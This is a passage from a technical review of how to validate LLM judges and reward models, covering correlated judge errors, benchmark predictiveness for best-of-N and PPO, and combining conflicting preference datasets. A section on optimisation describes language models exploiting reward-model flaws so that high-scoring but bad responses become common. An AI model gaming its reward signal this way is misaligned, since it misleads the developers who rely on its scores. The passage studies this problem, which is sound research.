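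Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three language-inference datasets and on whether online comments are toxic. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, instead asked seven small and medium-sized models whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, repeating the same question ten times for each model.

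The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent labellers that would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is zero if their errors are independent and one if they always err together. On Kohli's main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

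| Test | Nominal votes | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, language inference | 9 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 2.0 |
| Li and colleagues, language inference | 32 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues, toxicity | 32 | 1.7 |
| Zhang and Martinez, one model asked repeatedly (balanced half-correct test set) | 10 | 1.1 to 1.8 |

Difficult or ambiguous items could explain some of the correlation, but probably not most of it. On the 179 items in the main dataset where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli found that the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Choosing judges from different developers doesn't help much either. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

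Unanimous verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label differed from the human majority's on about 9% of them. Independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all have been wrong on the same item.

Kohli also estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison favors people, because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random from those recorded for each item and used the majority of the same labels as the truth. If most people misread an item in the same way, the method counts their answer as correct.

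The number also depends on what the panel is for. Li and colleagues also measured how well the 32 judges reproduced the full split of human opinion, not just the majority answer. Depending on the dataset, the judges' split matched the split among 100 people about as closely as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.75 people would. By a third measure, which counts how many different ways the judges deviate from human opinion, the panel was equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. But a more varied panel isn't necessarily more accurate, since its members can be wrong in more varied ways.

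Choosing judges carefully can make a panel slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with weaker judges that made different mistakes. On all four datasets, this increased the variety measure by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same 1,000 or so items, so some of the gain in accuracy may be due to chance.

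### Models that allow for correlated errors

The ordinary Dawid-Skene model doesn't solve the problem. On Kohli's main dataset, majority voting was right on 72.0% of items and Dawid-Skene on 70.7%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On one of the other datasets, Dawid-Skene did 0.8 points better than majority voting, but this closed only about a tenth of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

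For validation, the estimated error rates matter more than the combined labels. Zhang and Martinez fitted a latent class model that treats a judge's ten answers to the same question as independent. They did this in 42 settings, covering seven judges, three prompts and two sets of questions. The model's 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels. The model also underestimated the judge's total error in every setting, as one would expect if it treats consistent answers as accurate.

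Their alternative adds one parameter for the correlation between a judge's verdicts on the same item. Each item gets its own probability of acceptance, so the model can represent a judge that confidently accepts one wrong answer ten times and rejects another ten times. On the set in which about half of the answers were correct, the 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate and for the share of correct answers contained the true value about 90% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the method requires at least five verdicts per item. It also handles only repeated verdicts from one judge, and wouldn't remove a bias that several judges share.

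Other methods try to separate quality from influences that affect several judges, such as a common preference for length. One of these, CARE, reduces error by up to 25% according to its developers, as Kohli reports. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared CARE with Dawid-Skene and a new method, also called AGORA, on ratings from five judges. AGORA estimates how closely each judge's ratings follow a common quality scale. For ratings on a five-point scale, it uses five parameters per judge, while Dawid-Skene uses a table of 25 probabilities.

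The table shows the rank correlation between each method's combined scores and human ratings:

| Method | Summaries, all 1,600 | Summaries, 50 | Dialogue, all 360 | Dialogue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 |
| CARE | 0.544 | 0.534 | 0.688 | 0.662 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 |

Dawid-Skene's advantage over a simple average of the summary ratings almost disappears with only 50 items, which are too few to fill its tables. CARE does worse than Dawid-Skene on both full datasets, so allowing for shared influences didn't help here. AGORA performs best throughout, but the margins are small and its own developer ran the test. It also assumes that judges' errors are independent once the quality of an item is known, so it's better suited to a panel with some poor judges than to one with a shared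 bias.

### Adding a small trusted sample

A more dependable approach is to have experts check a random sample of the items. Suppose an AI judge reviews an evaluator's choices on 10,000 pairs and marks 24% of them as wrong. Experts review 200 of the same pairs. They find that the judge catches 80% of the evaluator's real mistakes but also marks 10% of its correct choices as wrong. If m is the evaluator's true error rate, then

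0.24 = 0.8m + 0.1(1 − m)

and m is 0.20. The evaluator's accuracy is therefore about 80%, instead of the 76% that the judge's verdicts suggest.

This correction removes the judge's bias, but on its own it wastes information. Because the judge's error rates come from only 200 pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points from counting the mistakes that the experts found. Fitting the expert labels and the judge's verdicts together reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points, as precise as 345 expert labels would be.

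In this example, 10,000 cheap verdicts are worth fewer than 150 extra expert labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more accurate estimates from very few trusted labels. They use those labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then fit all the data while keeping the estimates within those ranges. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that combine both kinds of label. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating its error rates separately in each group reduced the squared error by up to about 30%. That makes a typical error about 16% smaller, so even the best result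 is a moderate gain. The improvement was largest when trusted labels were scarce.

Trusted labels can also make weak judges useful. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, if the developer knows to reverse its verdicts. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) used half of each of four benchmarks to learn how to combine judges' verdicts into probabilities, and tested the result on the other half. On all four, keeping every judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. However, the reported losses, which measure the error in these probabilities, are surprisingly low. On JudgeBench, they imply that the combined judges typically gave the correct response a probability of about 98%, although individual judges make many mistakes on that benchmark. The finding that keeping every judge helps is therefore more reliable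 than the reported size of the improvement.

Zhang and Martinez found that when a judge accepts correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones, a trusted sample of labelled items improves the estimate of how many answers are correct but doesn't help identify which ones. The sample has to be random, or at least representative, because experts who check only the pairs on which the judges disagree will never see the mistakes that all the judges share.

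### What the estimated truth represents

Without trusted labels, the "truth" in a latent class model is whatever best explains the agreement between the labellers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) states that the hidden variable in its model represents the consensus preference of a panel of AI judges, not correctness. The paper uses the model to find verdicts that may be unreliable, for example because they change when the two responses swap places. On Chatbot Arena pairs, the majority verdict of 17 judges disagreed with the human vote 34% of the time overall and 19.5% of the time among the half of pairs that the method rated safest.

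The difference between consensus and correctness matters most when sources apply different criteria. Suppose A and B label for helpfulness, and each picks the more helpful response in 90% of pairs. C labels for safety and always picks the safer response, which is also the more helpful one in only 60% of pairs. A and B then agree on 82% of pairs, and C agrees with each of them on 58%. The formula gives accuracies of 0.90 for A and B and 0.60 for C, even though C makes no errors on safety.

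The 0.60 is a correct estimate of how often C picks the more helpful response, but a developer might read it as evidence that C's raters are careless. The estimated accuracies depend on which sources the developer happens to include. With two safety raters and one helpfulness rater, the model would measure accuracy against safety, and the helpfulness rater would score poorly.

A fourth labeller can expose some of these conflicts. If two labellers judge helpfulness and two judge safety, agreement will be much higher within each pair than between pairs, and a model that assumes a single true label for each item will fit badly. The developer then knows that the labellers used more than one criterion or that some of them share errors, but still has to decide which quality the evaluator should measure. If all four labellers favour long responses to a similar degree, the model may fit well even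 though its estimate of the truth includes that preference.

All of these methods also need labels from each source on the same items. For HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a developer would first have to get a common sample relabelled. MultiPref is a better starting point because its experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same pairs. But each human group contains many people, so a model that treats the experts as one labeller estimates the error rate of a typical expert and does not capture the differences among experts.

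## Which datasets predict how well an evaluator works in use?

A developer can also test an evaluator by using it to select responses or train a model, measuring how good the outcome is, and checking which dataset's accuracy figures predicted that outcome. This method needs a trustworthy measure of the outcome, but no preference dataset has to be correct. Training also takes a lot of compute, because each reward model under comparison needs its own run.

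No dataset has predicted outcomes well for every use. Accuracy on several benchmarks predicts fairly well how good an evaluator is at picking the best of several responses, but it predicts the results of reinforcement learning poorly once a reward model is reasonably accurate.

### Nine reward models tested by Arena's voters

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the first large test of this kind and introduced the PPE benchmark along with it:

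1. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Nine reward models each scored all the responses. A reward model's favourite became the preferred response in a pair, and a random pick from its ranking became the rejected one.
3. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of pairs by direct preference optimisation. The nine copies differed only in which reward model had chosen the pairs.
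4. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these copies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes.

| Reward model | Accuracy on Arena votes | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena rating of the trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
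| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

Each rating is uncertain by nine or ten points either way. The original Llama 3.1 8B had a rating of 1178, so training on the choices of the last four reward models brought no measurable improvement. The best copy gained 38 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of comparisons with the original.

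Accuracy on Arena votes predicted these ratings better than most of the alternatives. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations, but they had examined more than 70 combinations of metric and subject, and with only nine reward models, a few would correlate strongly by chance. For the plain accuracy figures in the table, the correlation is 0.71, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Most of that correlation depends on the two Athene models, without which it falls to 0.28. Those models come from a team that includes four of the study's authors, but the votes were blind, so this is no reason to doubt the ratings.

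OffsetBias is an exception. Its accuracy is slightly below the 59.8% that the length-only baseline scores on the same Arena votes. A developer who used that baseline as a cut-off would have rejected a reward model whose copy gained 22 points.

Agreement with Arena's leaderboard predicted training results less well than accuracy on single pairs did. Skywork Gemma ranked 20 language models in almost the same order as the voters did (a rank correlation of 0.95, the closest match of the nine), but it had the lowest pairwise accuracy and training on its choices didn't help. It may have given higher scores to responses from language models that people usually prefer, which doesn't help when all 16 responses come from one model.

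RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome across the nine reward models, so a developer couldn't have used RewardBench to choose among them. This doesn't mean that raising a RewardBench score makes a reward model worse. Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the scores covered a narrow range, and small differences between nine models can easily produce a negative correlation by chance.

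PPE's human-preference test set and the outcome it is meant to predict both come from Arena votes, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts also came from Arena. A reward model that shares the voters' tastes will score higher on both, even if a developer would call some of those tastes biases. PPE's results are therefore good evidence for someone who wants to please Arena's visitors, but much weaker evidence for someone who wants accurate or safe answers.

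Some details of the study reduce this concern. The researchers removed conversations flagged as harmful from the test set, so votes against refusals, which ruined an Arena-trained reward model's safety score, should matter less here. When they adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the best copy's lead over the original shrank only from 38 points to 32. PPE's correctness part doesn't use votes, and its accuracy figures correlate with the ratings at 0.60, or 0.29 without the Athene models. On this evidence, votes aren't clearly better than checkable answers at predicting what voters will like.

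### Selection and reinforcement learning favour different reward models

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in two uses. For best-of-N selection, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. Across the reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

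This figure depends partly on the choice of Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate the responses. The researchers also tried stronger language models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the reward model's choice among them mattered little. RewardBench 2 is therefore probably less informative for a developer whose model already answers most questions correctly.

For reinforcement learning, the team used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The trained models' average score on nine tasks depended on how each reward model was related to the model under training. In this table, lineage means the line of fine-tuned models from which a reward model was built. Tulu and Llama Instruct count as different lineages, although both derive from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B:

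| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 54.1 before training. The three reward models from another lineage (Llama 8B Instruct) had the best benchmark scores and made the best selections, but PPO with them raised the score by 0.4 to 2.3 points. PPO with the nine well-matched reward models raised it by about six points each, almost regardless of their benchmark scores. RewardBench 2 scores were useful for identifying very bad reward models but not for ranking the acceptable ones.

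The same experiment allows a direct comparison of five benchmarks. These correlations come from the published scores of the 14 reward models that weren't deliberately poor:

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 result | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
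| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |

With 14 reward models, the order of the top few benchmarks could be chance. The change of sign between the columns is less likely to be, and it comes mostly from the five mismatched reward models, which tend to score well on benchmarks and badly in PPO. Among the nine well-matched ones, RewardBench 2's correlation with the PPO result is only −0.26, and their PPO results differ by barely a point. Adding the three deliberately poor reward models changes the correlation to +0.72. Depending on which reward models it included, a study could therefore find that higher benchmark scores predict better or worse reinforcement learning results.

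Across the 14 reward models, the best-of-16 and PPO results are also negatively correlated (−0.54), so no benchmark could have predicted both well.

It is less certain that lineage is the cause, because all of these PPO runs trained the same language model and only three reward models came from a different lineage. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2 7B finished third even though it belonged to a different family from the Llama model it helped to train, while Skywork Llama 8B, which was built on Llama 3.1 8B, brought no improvement. That experiment used direct preference optimisation, so lineage may matter more when the reward model has to score new responses throughout training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

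### Can all the benchmarks' claims be true?

Several other benchmarks reportedly predict outcomes too. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score responses to real users' prompts in 49 kinds of situation. They report that its results predict best-of-N performance better than RewardBench's do, especially when the test requires an evaluator to rank one response above several others. *RM-Bench* claims a strong correlation between its results and the performance of trained models.

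*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, which tests six qualities separately using labels from PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs in which one response meets a particular user's stated needs and the other was written to ignore them.

| Benchmark | Outcome | Evaluators tested | Correlation with the outcome |
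|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | Arena votes after direct preference optimisation | 9 | 0.77 |
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 on seven benchmarks | 113 | 0.87 |
| RMB | Best-of-N on other alignment benchmarks | At most the 19 it ranks | Positive, and stronger than RewardBench's |
| RM-Bench, on the data of Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16; PPO | 14 | 0.81; −0.72 |
| MRMBench | Win rate after PPO | 10 | Above 0.8 for each quality |
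| Personalized RewardBench | AI judge's scores after best-of-16; after PPO | 6 | 0.26; 0.37 |

These findings can all be true because each concerns a different outcome and a different set of evaluators, but together they don't justify using the benchmark to choose a reward model for every purpose.

MRMBench's result depends heavily on which reward models Huo and colleagues compared. They trained all ten themselves, using two Llama models and five amounts of preference data between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs. More data and a larger model should improve both the benchmark score and the outcome, so many other measures of general quality would probably have correlated highly with the outcome too. All ten reward models started from Llama Instruct models but were used to train a separate fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a lineage mismatch like the one in Malik and colleagues' experiment. Since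 none of the ten was well matched, the comparison can't show how lineage affects the outcome.

MRMBench trains a small classifier to predict labels such as "harmful" from the reward model's internal representation of a response, so it also doesn't test which of two responses the reward model scores higher. Reversing the sign of every score would flip the reward model's choice on every pair but leave its MRMBench results unchanged. A reward model that scores unsafe answers higher could therefore do well on the harmlessness test if its internal representation distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones.

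The evidence for Personalized RewardBench is the weakest in the table. Ma and colleagues describe the correlation with outcomes as strong, but six reward models ranked at random would reach a correlation of 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. They argue that the rankings are robust because they tested each reward model on hundreds of pairs. That makes each model's accuracy figure more precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models. The personalised versions of Arena and PRISM had lower correlations (0.03 to 0.14), but that difference could also be due to chance.

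The outcome measure also favours Personalized RewardBench over those two datasets, because the AI judge scored the final responses using the same lists of user needs that determined the correct response in each pair. Ma and colleagues report that the judge's preferences matched human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But those pairs are easy, since human raters gave the preferred responses about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the rejected ones about 1.5. Best-of-16 responses from one small model probably differ much less.

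InternLM2 7B beats its 20B version on RMB, Personalized RewardBench and PPE's Arena votes, and the copy of Llama trained on its choices was also 31 points ahead in the ratings. The 20B version did better only on PPE's correctness part. A high benchmark score can still mislead. Skywork Gemma 27B scores 75.8% on RewardBench 2, higher than any of the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment, but the copy trained on its choices did no better with Arena's voters than the original Llama.

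### Why accuracy can fail under optimisation

A test set contains responses collected in advance. But a system that uses an evaluator for selection or training favors whatever responses the evaluator scores highest, so scoring mistakes that are rare in the test set can become common in use.

Suppose a reward model is always right, except that 1 response in 100 is bad but contains an odd feature that earns it a very high score. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a response, so pairwise accuracy is still about 98%. But when the same model picks the best of several candidates, it picks a flawed response whenever one is present. That happens 15% of the time with 16 candidates, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256.

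Frick and colleagues looked for this pattern by letting reward models choose from up to 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote the answers, InternLM2 7B's accuracy peaked at 56.5% as the number of candidates grew, then fell to 46.2% with all 32. With answers from Llama 3 8B, it fell from 60.8% to 58.1%. Random variation accounts for some of each drop, because a peak can't be lower than the final value. Still, the gap between a ten-point drop and a three-point drop suggests that how much accuracy a reward model loses with more candidates depends on which model wrote them.

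Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes the language model. If flawed responses earn high scores, training makes them more common, and the model may start to write responses that it would almost never have produced before. The test set can't contain these new responses because it predates them. The penalty that keeps a model near its starting point slows these changes but doesn't correct the reward model.

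The outcome studies probably understate the problem. In the experiment with Arena's voters, Llama had written every response before training began, so the reward models never scored anything the trained copies wrote. Malik and colleagues did use PPO, but they reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any decline later in training. A developer can pick the best checkpoint only with a trustworthy measure of quality other than the reward model.

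Average accuracy can also hide a reward model's weakness on some types of prompt. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's lower scores across prompt types predicted the outcome of training better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit any type of prompt on which the reward model is weak. This finding is tentative because it rests on nine reward models, but reporting accuracy for each type of prompt requires no extra testing.

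Pairwise accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Two reward models can rank every pair identically while one gives nearly equal scores to all of a language model's responses, which leaves the training algorithm little signal to learn from. Malik and colleagues cite research showing that both a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores affect reinforcement learning.

Some measures other than accuracy seem to help. Huo and colleagues measured how far each response lay, in the reward model's internal representation, from groups of labelled examples. During PPO, they ignored the reward for any response too far from every group. The resulting model beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. These win rates come from a single run of each method, but the comparison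 with random discarding suggests that rewards were less reliable for responses far from the labelled examples.

*reWordBench* (2025) compared an ordinary reward model with one trained to be robust to changes in its input. The robust one selected better outputs in best-of-64 selection, and fine-tuning a model on the selected responses also produced better outputs. Llama 3 70B judged the outputs, so a bias it shares with the robust reward model could explain part of the gain.

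### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta publicised a high Arena ranking for Llama 4 Maverick. The ranking was for an experimental chat version, and the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when Arena tested it.

Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions using the same kind of trait annotation they had used on preference datasets. The Arena version wrote longer, friendlier answers with more emojis. Arena's voters are known to favour at least one of these traits, longer answers.

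Arena's operators said that Meta had customised the experimental version for human preference, but Meta hasn't explained how. It could have trained the model with a reward model based on votes, or tried several styles and kept the one that people liked best. Nobody has varied the length, tone and content of the answers separately, so we also don't know how much each contributes to the difference in ranking. The case shows that two versions of one model can rank far apart on Arena and differ visibly in style, but it isn't evidence that optimising for Arena's votes made Maverick worse at anything else.

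## How should a validation be designed and reported when the datasets conflict?

A validation with conflicting datasets can follow seven steps, and the developer should complete the first four before seeing any scores:

1. State the quality that the evaluator should measure and how the developer will use it.
2. Choose sources with known and different biases.
3. Predict where the evaluator should agree with each source and where it shouldn't.
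4. Have raters from each source relabel a common sample of pairs.
5. Score each source separately, with intervals.
6. Run simple baselines on the same pairs.
7. Read the pairs on which the evaluator and the sources disagree.

### From the intended use to written predictions

"Helpfulness" is too broad for step 1, whereas "picks the more accurate of two answers to patients' questions, when both come from the same model" is specific enough to show which pairs to collect. It also settles some conflicts between datasets. For example, if two sources disagree only about jokes, their disagreement is irrelevant to an evaluator of accuracy.

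Step 2 can use triangulation, which *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines as combining results from several approaches whose main biases are unrelated. Agreement is most convincing when those biases would have pushed the results in opposite directions. For example, a rule that picks the longer response agrees with MultiPref's experts on about 65% of pairs but scores only 40% on RewardBench. If an evaluator scores 80% on both, a simple preference for long or short answers can't explain its results.

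*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* stresses that researchers should choose the approaches together, in advance, and vary the method, the population or the measurement. For preference data, a developer might combine users' votes on their own conversations, choices by experts who look up each claim, and results from a program that checks answers.

The predictions in step 3 should cover kinds of pair as well as whole datasets. For an evaluator of accuracy, they might look like this:

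| Kind of pair | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One answer contains a factual error | At least 85% agreement with experts who check claims |
| Both answers are accurate and one is longer | Picks the longer answer 45–55% of the time |
| One answer refuses and the other is unsafe | None, because accuracy doesn't decide these pairs |

Writing down predictions before a test is useful even when they turn out wrong, because it lets readers see which results surprised the researchers. Norman and colleagues wrote down seven hypotheses before testing the newest judges in their study. They expected kappas of at most 0.05 on RewardBench, because the benchmark always lists the preferred response first. After they randomised the order, the kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90. They also expected three reasoning models to show little position bias, but only one did.

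### Relabelling, intervals and baselines

Having raters relabel the same sample shows how much the raters themselves disagree, and using language models as raters makes this check cheaper. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) derived preference pairs from one model's annotations of 2,400 responses, then derived them again from three other models' annotations of the same responses. The preferred response stayed the same in 91.7% of cases and reversed in 1.2%, and the remaining pairs presumably lost a clear preference. The choice of judge therefore mattered little. But the four models may share biases, so this check can't replace relabelling by lawyers if the developer cares about lawyers' preferences.

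Step 5 needs intervals for differences as well as scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error of the difference between two systems on the same questions. This paired comparison is usually more precise, because items where both systems do equally well cancel out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that one error bar per system can't, in general, support every comparison on a leaderboard.

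Comparing judges by whether their confidence intervals overlap can mislead. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on 1,248 human-reviewed citation decisions. All the confidence intervals for factual support overlapped, and the paper describes the judges as statistically indistinguishable. Overlap alone doesn't establish that, since a paired test can find a reliable difference between two judges whose separate intervals overlap.

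Pairs from the same conversation aren't independent, so confidence intervals that assume independence are too narrow. Suppose 500 pairs come from 100 conversations, five from each, and the evaluator's results within a conversation correlate at 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as for independent pairs, so a margin of error of four points becomes about six. This kind of mistake seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small.

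The baselines in step 6 should include preferring longer responses, preferring shorter ones, and using other surface features. AI judges are also worth testing with two copies of the same response. Any consistent preference between the copies must come from something other than their content, such as their positions.

A judge can pass a null test without being useful. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) treats valid output, behaviour on clones and usefulness for a particular target as separate requirements. Its 102-row study passed every clone test but missed both strict thresholds for usefulness. A larger extension passed both of the paper's working thresholds overall, but strict alignment on precise instructions was only 0.377, so an overall pass can hide a category in which the judge does badly.

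### A worked example

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that gives everyday advice and wants an evaluator to choose among its draft replies. The evaluator should judge how useful a reply is to the person who asked. The developer has preference data from votes on a public chat site, choices by paid raters recruited in several countries, and choices by professional advisers. Each source has 500 independent pairs.

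| Source | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public votes | 78% | 70% | +8 ± 3.9 |
| Recruited raters | 58% | 69% | −11 ± 3.8 |
| Professional advisers | 70% | 68% | +2 ± 3.9 |

Each score has a margin of error of about four points. The margins on the leads assume that the evaluators choose differently on 20% of the pairs in each source. Evaluator 1 is clearly better at predicting public votes and clearly worse at predicting the recruited raters' choices. The results don't show which evaluator is better at predicting the advisers' labels.

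Three simple ways of combining the scores give different answers:

| Rule | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.7 | 69.0 | −0.3 ± 2.2 |
| Half for public votes, a quarter for each other source | 71.0 | 69.25 | +1.75 ± 2.4 |
| Lowest score on any source | 58 | 68 | −10 ± 6 |

Neither average shows a reliable difference. The developer would need about 22,000 pairs per source to establish a lead as small as the 0.3 points found under equal weights. The difference between the lowest scores is large enough to be convincing.

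It helps to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter. If the developer chose three points, the evaluators would count as equivalent under equal weights, because the whole interval (−2.6 to +1.9) lies within three points of zero. With half the weight on public votes, the result would be inconclusive, because the interval extends to +4.1.

Evaluator 1 scores 20 points higher on public votes than on the recruited raters' choices. The common sample can help explain why. Suppose chat-site users and the recruited raters label the same 400 pairs, and Evaluator 1 agrees with the users on 72% and the raters on 64%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to eight, so differences between the original pairs probably account for much of it. The developer should then check which source's prompts and replies are more like the assistant's. The remaining eight points reflect differences in how the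 two groups labelled the same pairs, which may include random error as well as different preferences.

### How should the sources be combined?

A single pooled score uses all the data and gives a clear decision. *DualEval* provides some of the best evidence for pooling, although it ranks language models instead of evaluators. It estimates one ability per model from correct-answer labels and a reward model's preferences. In mathematics, rankings based on correctness alone and preferences alone had a rank correlation of only 0.57. The joint ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the correctness ranking and 0.73 with the preference ranking. It was also more stable when the researchers replaced their reward model with a weaker public one. The two joint rankings in mathematics correlated at 0.99, compared with about 0.62 for the preference-only rankings.

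The main objection to pooling datasets is that it hides how much weight each one gets. *DualEval*'s joint ranking is closer to correctness in mathematics but slightly closer to preferences on its miscellaneous questions, even though both kinds of data have the same nominal weight. Pooling raw pairs can create a larger imbalance. If a developer merges HH-RLHF's 169,000 comparisons with MultiPref's 10,461 pairs, HH-RLHF gets 94% of the weight only because it is larger.

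Averaging by source doesn't fully solve this, because sources can duplicate one another. Suppose the developer adds a second collection of public votes, with the same scores as the existing one, and averages all four sources equally. Evaluator 1 then leads by 71.0 to 69.25, as it did when public votes had half the weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) addresses this with weights that account for how similar the benchmarks are. It also points out that there is no automatic reason to treat benchmarks equally, as there is with voters.

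A plain average also assumes that a point on one source is worth the same as a point on any other. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) questions this assumption and offers eight voting rules as alternatives. Under one of the simplest rules, each source votes for the evaluator that scores higher on it. Evaluator 1 would win two votes to one, but the deciding vote would come from a two-point lead among the advisers that could easily be due to chance.

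Voting can also fail to produce a consistent ranking when there are more than two candidates. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and brevity as voters that rank language models on HELM MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so the ranking was circular. The paper searched over sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 subjects.

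Averaging ranks avoids cycles but can make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama 2, which came last, to a ranking in world history, Claude 3 Opus dropped from third to fifth, behind two models it had previously beaten. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule for three or more candidates can avoid both problems for every possible set of rankings, unless it ignores unanimous preferences or lets one voter decide everything.

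Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting can still work when the rankings have enough structure. One sufficient condition is that the candidates can be placed on a single line, such as from fast to accurate, so that each measure ranks them lower the further they are from its top-ranked candidate. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures. Speed and accuracy probably conflict more than most preference datasets do, so these figures don't show how often evaluators would form cycles. A weighted average of accuracies can't produce either problem, because each evaluator's average depends only on its own scores.

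**A weighted score for a named population** makes clear whose preferences the evaluator should predict. If half of the assistant's users resemble the public voters and a quarter resemble each of the other groups, Evaluator 1's average of 71.0 estimates its accuracy for a typical user, provided that the pairs also resemble real use. But a good average can hide poor accuracy for a minority. Evaluator 1 predicts the recruited raters' choices only eight points better than guessing, and its 78% accuracy on public votes doesn't help the people those raters represent.

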